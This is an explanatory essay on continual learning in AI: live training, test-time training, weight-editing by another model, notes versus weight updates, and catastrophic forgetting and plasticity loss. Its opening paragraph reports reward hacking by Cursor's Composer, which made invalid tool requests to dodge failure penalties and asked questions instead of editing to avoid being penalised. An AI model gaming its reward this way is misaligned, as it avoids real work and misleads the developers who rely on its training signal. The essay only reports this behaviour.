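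The training also produced two kinds of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its developers want. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

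Live training is also inefficient. Each cycle uses several times as much text as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered. Jackson and colleagues say the method needs large batches because users' reactions are a very noisy signal.

### Training on a document

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on a particular problem or document. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) used it in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* to help a model read long texts. A standard language model uses full attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one, so each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. Their model, TTT-E2E, attends to only the last 8,000 tokens. To retain older information, it updates its weights by gradient descent after every 1,000 tokens, based on how well it predicted them.

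A text of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 updates. These updates change one type of layer in the last quarter of the network. Each updated part also has a second layer of this type, which stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

Ordinary pretraining does not prepare a model well to learn by updating its weights as it reads. In a small experiment with a network that had no attention, these updates barely improved its predictions. Tandon and colleagues then let the network update itself as it read each training text, measured its loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to lower that loss. After this training, the network predicted short texts almost as well as one with full attention.

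On texts of 128,000 tokens, a version with 3 billion weights had a slightly lower loss than a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. Most of the difference in loss came early in the text, and by the end the two models had about the same loss.

TTT-E2E was much worse at recalling exact details. When the researchers hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention found it 99 per cent of the time and TTT-E2E only 6 per cent. At this length and at 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, TTT-E2E's success rate almost exactly matched the share of the text that fits in its 8,000-token window. The weight updates apparently stored general patterns but almost none of the details.

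The changes are also temporary. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes test-time updates as lasting for a session. A later experiment, *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), found that it matters which passages a model trains on, and had the model pick out the relevant ones first.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the weight changes, without gradient descent during use. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing technique called context distillation, in which one copy of a model answers questions with a document in its input and another copy learns to give the same answers without the document. This works, but it requires a new round of training for every document. Charakorn and colleagues therefore trained a separate network with 309 million weights that takes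 in a document and predicts the weight changes that this training would produce.

The changes take the form of a LoRA adapter, a compact add-on to the model's original weights:

W′ = W + α × B × A

*W* is one of the model's tables of weights, *A* and *B* are two much thinner tables, and *α* sets the size of the change. If *W* has 2,000 rows and 9,000 columns, it contains 18 million numbers, while a *B* with 8 columns and an *A* with 8 rows together contain only 88,000.

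In a test, a model with 2 billion weights received the adapter for a short passage and then answered questions about the passage 82.5 per cent as well as it did with the text in its input. On one set of long documents, the figure was 86 per cent, and producing the adapter took about a fifth of a second. Ordinary context distillation with 25 practice questions reached 75 per cent and took nearly eight minutes per document.

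Doc-to-LoRA is very fast, but it can only give a model what is in the text. Charakorn and colleagues also suggest that the adapter may make the model assume that every later question is about the document.

*Internalizer* (2026) applied the same idea to DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The model correctly predicted 84.9 per cent of a document's tokens when given an adapter made from that document, which could be up to 4,096 tokens long. That was about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This tests recitation, and the developers describe the system as a basis for further work rather than a finished model.

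### Training on a single hard problem

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, was an early example of using reinforcement learning on the problem a system is trying to solve. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof first trained on millions of problems over several weeks. During that year's Olympiad, it generated variations of each contest problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted, repeating this until it had solved the original problem.

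AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program solved a fourth, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal and behind 58 contestants. Some problems took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, the clearest published case of a model surpassing the best human results through weight changes during use. The researchers started with an open model of about 120 billion weights and gave it one problem at a time, with a program to score its answers. At each of 50 steps, the model made 512 attempts, and the training program then updated a LoRA adapter.

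The system needs only one excellent answer, so it rewards attempts differently from ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose three attempts score 0.2, 1.0 and 1.1. Their average is 0.77, so the ordinary method would make both of the better attempts more likely. TTT-Discover instead gives an attempt with score *R* a weight of

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over all the attempts) − 1

The larger *β* is, the more the best attempt counts. If *β* is 30, the weights are −1.00, −0.86 and +1.86, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. The system also starts many attempts from earlier solutions. It chooses these solutions with a rule like AlphaGo Zero's, but rates each one by the best result it has led to instead of the average.

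One of the problems, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size. For each possible difference, we count the pairs of numbers, one from each set, that differ by that amount. The aim is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible. This minimum, divided by *n*, approaches a constant as *n* grows, but nobody knows its exact value. Before AI systems worked on the problem, mathematicians had shown that the constant lay between 0.379005 and 0.380927.

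The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human results, other AI systems, and the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without learning.

| Problem | Better if | Best human | Best other AI system | Same model, no learning | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
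| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an Nvidia H100 chip (microseconds) | lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, geometry | higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling | higher | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data | higher | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

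The system failed to beat the top human entry in a second chip-programming contest and only matched the best known answers on a circle-packing problem. Some of its wins were small. It won the geometry contest by about 0.01 per cent, after starting from another AI's program that would have placed fifth. On Erdős's problem, it closed less than 3 per cent of the gap between the two bounds. The chip program was a bigger advance, cutting the running time by 15 per cent on the H100 and by about half on the older A100.

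Some of the gain can come from making many attempts rather than from learning. On Erdős's problem, the model beat the human record even without learning, and learning together with the reuse of earlier solutions accounted for about 60 per cent of the total gain. For the chip program, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two parts separately. Reusing solutions without changing the model's weights gave a time of 2,061 microseconds, and learning without reuse gave 5,274. Neither beat the best human entry, but the two together did, with a time of 1,203.

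### What the single-problem gains required

A TTT-Discover run costs about $500. It has 50 steps of 512 attempts each, and at an average of 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes about 410 million tokens. The steps have to run one after another. In the mathematics problems, the code from each attempt can run for up to ten minutes, so even if all the attempts in a step ran at once, running the code could take more than eight hours, in addition to the time needed to write the attempts.

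The method also needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. A program that runs 1 per cent faster gets a slightly higher reward, so the system can build on it. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so if every early attempt fails, the system has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof avoided this by practising on variations of the problem, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe sparse and yes-or-no rewards as future work. The score can also be a poor guide to what people want. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the cell-data result, warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight.

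There is little evidence that the gains carried over to other problems. TTT-Discover starts each problem from the original weights, and the researchers designed it to solve one problem without generalising. They tested each trained model only on its own problem. The chip program that the system optimised for the H100 also beat the best human entries on three other chips, but this does not mean that the model had become a better programmer.

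Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem improved a model's performance on other problems from the same collection, so some carry-over between problems is possible in principle. But Byrnes's argument requires a brain-like learner that keeps what it learned from one discovery and uses it to make the next. TTT-Discover doesn't do this, because it makes each discovery separately.

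A follow-up experiment, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), reduces the computation needed by training only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a larger model writes the full solutions. Here too, the small model trains on one problem at a time. It would be closer to what Byrnes has in mind if it kept learning across many problems.

### One model editing another

In November 2026 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could usefully edit another model's weights without gradient descent. They gave Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to repeat itself. According to the Russian-language article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), 93 per cent of the model's answers on a mathematics test hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072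 weights, about 0.016 per cent of the total. The model's mathematics score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and its instruction-following score rose from 21 to 62.3 per cent. The Russian business publication Инк reports that the successful session took about 20 hours.

The edit reduced the share of answers that hit the limit to 33 per cent, which is enough to explain the whole improvement. The model did not learn any mathematics from it. The same approach produced no significant gain on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops. Astra repaired a local fault in another model, while its own weights stayed the same.

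Later work suggests that this skill is still limited. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on reading, repairing and writing networks. The models could read small networks and write ones that controlled simple systems, but could not yet repair language models. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from trying many changes and keeping the best, rather than from understanding the weights. That may not matter to a developer who just wants a better model, but it does affect whether a model could use this method to learn a new subject, where there may be no single fault to find.

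### What companies have released

As of December 2026, Cursor is the clearest example of a widely used AI product whose live training changes its model's weights every few hours. Cursor has said it is exploring versions for particular organisations and types of work and adapting the method to longer tasks, but it described both as plans.

The main chatbots and agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still appear to have fixed weights between releases. They adapt to users mostly through stored notes and long inputs. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-6 would adapt to individual users. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*, he emphasised memory for preferences and routines, which does not require changing the weights. Companies may be doing more internally, as Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can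 see only what the companies publish.

Test-time training is available to anyone willing to set it up, though the tools are for specialists. Yuksekgonul and colleagues released their code, which they ran on a commercial training service from Thinking Machines, and Charakorn and colleagues also released theirs. Neither tool makes a chatbot keep learning from its work.

### Why release has been slow

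It is often unclear what a model should learn from a conversation. A programmer may keep an edit because it is correct or because nobody has noticed a bug in it. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Chen and colleagues found that models can train successfully on their own output when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, but that the results get worse when it cannot. Much professional work has no answers that a program can check.

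Teaching a model something useful can damage its other abilities. Hou and colleagues review experiments in which training a language model on a series of new tasks weakened its general ability, instruction following and safety training. Some of the lost ability was recoverable, and keeping the network's lower layers fixed prevented much of that loss. But a company with millions of users has little reason to risk making its model worse at other tasks for a small improvement on recent ones.

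Privacy is a particular problem for a shared model. If it trains on one company's code, it might later reproduce some of that code for a competitor, and nobody can reliably remove the code from the weights afterwards. Giving each customer a separate adapter would prevent this kind of leak, but each adapter would learn from only one customer's experience, and the provider would have many more versions to maintain.

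Those versions would also be hard to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is concerned that a safety evaluation applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test. At one update every five hours, a company could release more than 1,700 versions a year. Cursor's automatic tests can catch a drop in coding ability, but a slow investigation by outside experts would be out of date before it finished. If each user had a separate adapter, there could be millions of different models, and the more each one learned, the less a test of the original would apply to it.

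Training on a single problem, as TTT-Discover does, avoids most of these difficulties. A program scores the answers, no customer data is involved, and the user can check the final solution and delete the altered model. This makes TTT-Discover much easier to use safely than a model that learns continuously from all its users, but deleting the altered model also deletes anything it learned that might have helped with the next problem.

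## Whether notes and long context can replace changes to the weights

An agent that keeps its lessons in text avoids most of the problems of updating a model's weights. Its operator can read the notes, delete a bad one, keep each customer's notes separate and transfer them all to the next model. A coding agent typically keeps a file of lessons and reads it at the start of every session. When part of the file gets long, the agent can move it to a separate document, or "skill", and open that document only for relevant work. Developers can also leave the full record of past work in the model's input and have the agent summarise the record once it no longer fits.

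Byrnes thinks text cannot do everything that weight changes can. If he is wrong, today's language models already have the kind of learning he expects to take a brain-like AGI past human level.

### Why Byrnes thinks new ideas must enter the weights

In March 2026 Byrnes asked readers to imagine a transformer that learns to predict another program's moves as that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random weights and improves over a million rounds of learning. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to copy the play it has seen, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves the way the original program would.

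With unlimited computing power, an ideal predictor could work out the program's learning algorithm and simulate it. A real transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of updates is to run them.

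Part of the difficulty is that a transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, usually dozens, and nothing can move from a later layer back to an earlier one during that pass. One commenter on the essay points out that a network with *D* layers can therefore imitate only about *D* steps of gradient descent in one pass, however long its input is. Byrnes accepts that models can learn a little this way, perhaps as much as people can learn in a minute.

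Byrnes's main example is linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on it in the finished model's input. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student learns these ideas over weeks, and each becomes familiar as the student's brain changes. The model would have to make sense of all of them again for every token it wrote. Its own notes would not help, because it would have to make sense of those from scratch too.

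Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it. He says the argument does not show that language models are stupid or that they can never become superintelligent.

### Replies to the argument

The main reply is that a model can write down its reasoning. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so conclusions from the last layer can reach the early layers on the next pass. A model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs 600,000 layers of computation in sequence. The model might write an explanation of a matrix, read it easily, and use it to understand eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its early layers, and to try a different explanation when it doesn't understand the first.

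Byrnes answers that written reasoning only adds another chapter to the textbook, which will not help if no textbook can explain eigenvectors to this model in a single pass. Another commenter notes that choosing a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the activations behind that choice contain thousands of numbers.

But a model also stores some of its activations for every token it has read and can use them when processing later tokens. The commenter who defended written reasoning argues that these stored activations work somewhat like changed weights. After reading a good explanation of matrices, the model could keep a detailed representation of the idea and use it whenever the word comes up again. However, each layer can use only what the same layer stored earlier. The early layers store only the results of shallow processing, so a new idea that took many layers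 to work out is available only late in the next pass.

Using an idea often takes far fewer steps than learning it, though Byrnes's answer seems to assume it takes nearly as many. Good notes can save a reader most of the work. But people find such notes easy to use partly because their brains have already changed, so it remains uncertain how much notes can help a network with fixed weights.

Another reply accepts much of Byrnes's argument but doubts that it will matter soon, because language models already know statistics, programming and machine learning, and a lot of useful AI research combines existing ideas. Byrnes makes a similar point about programming tasks that take a person eight hours. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new.

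### Predictions from 2026

Several commentators expected notes and long context to be enough in practice. In February 2026, Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year. He added that anything a company trained into one model's weights would have to be trained again when a better model came out a few months later.

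The policy writer Dean Ball changed his mind after using coding agents. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier work and found, for example, that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before. Ball thought a software engineer would learn the same kind of detail on the job. The economist Samuel Hammond called in-context learning "(almost) all you need", because stored activations make a model behave as if its weights had changed. He also described how developers might later convert those activations into a small weight change, so he was partly predicting changes to the weights.

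The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks notes cannot replace changes to the weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each has one session, writes notes for the next student and leaves. He argues that no set of notes would ever let the next student play well on the first try.

The example is convincing for physical skills, which are hard to put into words, but less so for programming or law, where much of the work is already text. In most of the jobs people give it, a language model is also more like an experienced saxophonist reading notes on an unfamiliar piece than like a beginner.

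### What notes and long context have delivered

Notes clearly help when the same problem comes back. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave two models 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, four times each. After each conversation, the agent could save a rule to a memory store. If it had failed the task, it saw the correct actions first. Average success rose from 6.4 to 17.0 per cent for Mistral Large and from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth.

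However, neither model did better on its first try at a task, even late in the round, when the store held lessons from most of the other tasks. The agents had learned to handle particular situations but apparently had not become better at banking in general. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The notes did carry over between models. Mistral Large reached 28.9 per cent with Sonnet's notes, well above its result with its own.

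Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, designed tasks in which earlier work should help with later work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. An agent that learns how the database is organised needs fewer queries, until a reorganisation halfway through makes some of its knowledge wrong. The researchers compared each agent with a copy that remembered nothing:

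gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in its input, gained an average of 25.4 per cent across six kinds of task. A gain of that size would raise a score of 40 out of 100 without memory to about 55. More elaborate memory systems generally did no better. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history gave a 20.1 per cent gain for $18, while a system that maintained a playbook of lessons gave 8.6 per cent for $63. Agents often failed to correct early mistakes despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights, so the remaining room for improvement does not show that such a method would do better.

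The test most relevant to Byrnes's argument is whether experience makes an agent a better researcher. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, and another started afresh every time. The copies with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through the time limit, and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

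Experience mostly helped agents produce a first working solution sooner. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with much better solutions, by 7.6 points, while the stronger Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly worse than their fresh copies. Agents sometimes applied an old lesson where it did not fit. On the artificial data sets, though, experience did more to help four of the five agents find good solutions quickly on every later problem than on the first, which suggests that useful experience can build up. Each series had only a few short problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about what months of research experience would do.

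### Context against weight updates

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them. It then learned by keeping successful attempts in its input, by updating an adapter through reinforcement learning, or by doing both.

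Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *CLaaS* with the slightly smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had to keep following its instructions while another model tried to persuade it to break them, adapting as Qwen3-8B improved. Updating Qwen3-8B's weights during 100 of these scenarios nearly tripled its success rate, while adding examples to its input did not help.

| Task | No learning | Context only | Weights only | Both |
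|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in a code library | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average of these four | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Following rules under attack (Fallah and colleagues) | 27.2% | 24.1% | 75.2% | – |

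The difference probably depends on what the model has to learn. It can pick up a fact, such as where an app keeps its files, from one earlier attempt in its input. Resisting manipulation is more of a habit, and examples may not change a habit much. The database tasks fit this explanation. With old attempts in its input, the model increasingly submitted answers without running any query to check them, and adding reinforcement learning brought the checking back.

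Weight updates did best relative to context on the database tasks, the longest series, with 44 tasks against 21 or 22 in the others. Their lead there was only 0.4 points, too small to show that weight updates work better over long series. Fallah and colleagues tested their own system on a single kind of task, though it also did well on scenarios it had not yet trained on, scoring 61.2 per cent against 28.3 for context.

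The type of weight update also matters. The best method in *CLaaS* was self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen the feedback teaches one that has not. When Mirtaheri and colleagues used the same method without context, average success fell to 27.1 per cent, below that of the model that learned nothing.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B and finds that none was best overall. A method that repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions raised performance on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but lost nearly all the gain when the model moved on to biology. On facts that had changed in Wikipedia, the same method learned the most new facts but made the model's answers about unchanged facts worse. Reinforcement learning updated facts with less damage, but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports,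 where the feedback was very noisy. A form of self-distillation did well on the share prices but badly on the changed facts.

Some of the forgetting in that study came from how the method kept its notes. A system that stored the finance instructions separately and reopened them when needed would not have lost them. The study also used a small model with its reasoning mode turned off, so the model did not produce the written reasoning that Byrnes's critics rely on.

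None of these experiments tests the central claim about linear algebra, because their tasks involve facts, procedures and habits that a model can pick up in a few steps rather than many new concepts that build on one another.

### The proofs of 2026

Long proofs are closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because each part depends on earlier ones. Some of the year's results mainly extended or combined existing ideas. In May an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), it used ideas from a distant field. Byrnes would expect a model that has read nearly everything to be good at combining ideas in this way.

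In September another OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. Most of the concepts were therefore already available, but the model still had to keep track of a very long argument and build on its own intermediate results.

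The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to explain as a combination of old ideas. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

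OpenAI's models also went beyond what experts believed. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes their disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard some problems are to solve. The assumption was widely held, and hundreds of papers relied on it.

A new construction is a much smaller advance than a new field such as linear algebra, but it is evidence against the stronger view that language models can only rearrange concepts from their training data.

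It is unclear whether the models' weights changed while they worked on the proofs, so it is also unclear what the proofs imply about notes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says that the company tests models on open problems during development, and that the May disproof came from such a test. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* reports that hundreds of further results were a by-product of giving one unreleased model 4,000 problems. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while they test it, but AlphaProof trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve, so testing does not rule out weight changes. According to OpenAI's dates, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the models proved the Yang–Mills result on September 9 and a related result about the strong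 nuclear force on September 18. They may have read the first proof while working on the second, trained on it, or done neither.

If the weights stayed fixed, written reasoning can support new constructions and very long chains of argument, which is more than we would expect from Byrnes's account. If the weights changed, the proofs fit his claim that new ideas must enter the weights, but they would also count against his belief that language models cannot invent useful concepts and train themselves on the results. He could reply that a proof checker gave the models a reliable way to check their work, which most fields lack.

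The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, would be a better test. Witten thinks there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on for this half. If a model with fixed weights found this proof, that would be strong evidence that notes and context can support new concepts as well as new proofs.

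## Why learning without end damages a network, and the remedies

Updating a network's weights to learn new things can damage it in two ways. The network may lose what it already knew (catastrophic forgetting), or it may slowly get worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity). A brain-like AGI that improved just by learning for longer would have to avoid both.

### How one task overwrites another

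Suppose a network has three weights, *s*, *a* and *b*, which all start at zero. On task A it outputs *s* + *a*, and the right answer is 4. On task B it outputs *s* + *b*, and the right answer is 10. Both tasks use *s*.

Training on task A raises *s* and *a* equally, because each has the same effect on the output, until both are 2. Training on task B then starts with an output of 2, so *s* and *b* each rise by 4 to bring it to the correct 10. But *s* is now 6, so the output on task A has risen from 4 to 8.

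The network could have solved both tasks, for example with *s* = 2, *a* = 2 and *b* = 8. Gradient descent did not find this solution because the error on task B carries no information about which weights solve task A. If training had alternated between the tasks, the weights would have settled at about *s* = 4.67, *a* = −0.67 and *b* = 5.33, which also solves both.

*Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) describes the same effect in a standard test with handwritten digits. A simple network that sees all ten digits in random order learns to classify nearly all of them correctly. If it sees only 0s and 1s, then only 2s and 3s, and so on, it ends up recognising 8s and 9s and does little better than guessing on the rest. An online learner is especially prone to this problem because it learns from experience in whatever order it comes. People cope well with such sequences. For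 example, a driver who spends a winter on snow can still drive on a dry road.

### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether networks can keep learning new things, regardless of whether they remember old ones. They used photographs of 1,000 kinds of object to create a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

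The networks scored up to 88 per cent on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

In another test, the researchers added new kinds of object five at a time. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds the network fell behind a fresh one trained on the same pictures, and by 100 kinds its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Forgetting could not explain the gap, because the researchers kept the old pictures in the training data.

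Reinforcement learning can cause the problem even when the task never changes, because the learner's own behaviour keeps changing the data. A standard algorithm controlling a simulated ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps the ant failed every time.

Inside these networks, many units had become dormant, others had become near-copies of each other, and the weights had often grown large. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives each unit a score based on a running average of

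size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The program periodically resets the unit with the lowest score. It gives the unit random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the unit does not affect the network's output at first. The program then does not reset that unit again until it has had time to become useful. In one layer of 512 units, this meant about one reset every 200 updates. The method preserved the network's ability to learn over thousands of picture tasks, and with a small penalty on large weights, it kept the ant improving for 50 million steps.

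### Loss of plasticity in language models

These networks were small, and language models might be large enough to avoid the problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

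The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. Larger ones improved at first, since knowing other languages helped, and declined later. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began roughly followed

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where *P* is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that a model with a billion weights would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens and one with 7 billion after 9 trillion. This fits earlier work by Jacob Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent sign of this at 2 trillion.

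Extending the formula to the largest models is risky. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which trained on 33 trillion tokens, counting only the weights active for each token puts the start of the decline at about 45 trillion tokens, while counting all the weights puts it at about 800 trillion. The measured effects were also small, often only a per cent or two, so they are evidence that a model learns more slowly, not that it cannot learn.

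Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so changing languages was not the only cause. Dormant units do not fully explain the decline either. In one model, more than 95 per cent of a layer's units went dormant, but a smaller model kept getting worse after its share of dormant units stopped rising. Resetting units, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test, may therefore be only part of the solution for language models.

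### How long a memory can last

Theorists have also worked out how long memories last in an idealised brain that never stops storing new ones. The simplest case is a synapse with two settings, weak and strong. Each new memory requires a particular setting at every synapse, and a synapse adopts it with probability *q*. A share *q* of the synapses therefore records the memory at first. Each later memory leaves a synapse alone with probability 1 − *q*, so after *t* more memories the share still recording the original is

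q(1 − q)^t

which is close to q × e^(−qt) when *q* is small.

Other memories add noise. Ignoring constant factors, a memory's strength relative to that noise is √N × q(1 − q)^t after *t* new memories, where *N* is the number of synapses, and the memory is lost when this falls to about 1. With the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, √N is 10 million. If *q* is one half, a memory's strength starts at 5 million but halves with each new memory, so it is lost after about 22. Doubling the number of synapses would raise that number by only half. If *q* is one in a million, the memory lasts through 2.3 million others, but its strength starts at only 10, so a partial reminder may fail to retrieve it.

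Adding more levels to each synapse extends memory lifetime by only a limited factor. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (Fusi, 2017) cites 2007 work by Fusi and Larry Abbott showing that *m* levels multiply the lifetime by at most *m*². Biological synapses seem to have no more than 26 distinguishable levels, which gives a factor of 676 at best. The lifetime still grows only logarithmically with *N*.

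| Type of synapse | Initial strength | Lifetime, in memories |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, fast | √N | log N |
| Two levels, slow | about 1 | √N |
| *m* levels | √N / m | m² log N |
| Several linked timescales | √(N / log N) | N / log N |

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, designed the synapse in the last row of the table. They compare it to a line of beakers joined by tubes, with each beaker twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide as the one before. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and storing a memory adds or removes liquid there. The change then spreads gradually to the other beakers. Liquid can also flow back, so the large beakers slowly restore the first one's level after a brief disturbance.

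In this design, a memory's strength falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the memory's age, instead of exponentially, which is about as slow as possible. A synapse's strength is the sum of all its past changes, each shrunk according to its age, and the variance of that sum depends on the squares of the shrinking factors. With 1/√t, the squares are 1/t, so their total grows only logarithmically. If memories faded more slowly, the total would grow much faster and push the synapse's strength to its limits.

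Each extra beaker makes the longest timescale four times as long. With twelve beakers, it reaches about 34 million memories, or 64 years at one memory a minute. Benna and Fusi calculate that this design could increase a human brain's capacity almost 10 million times compared with earlier models. The calculation assumes random, unrelated memories and a perfect way of reading the synapses, and the advantage shrinks drastically if strengthening and weakening are out of balance.

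A brain-like machine whose weights were all coarse and quick to learn would therefore forget almost at once, however large it was. It could avoid this by learning on several timescales, as Benna and Fusi propose, or by using more precise weights. Fusi's 2017 review gives a memory lifetime proportional to *N*, the number of synapses, when each synapse has about √N levels. A machine with 10¹² weights would need about a million levels per weight, which a 32-bit number can easily provide.

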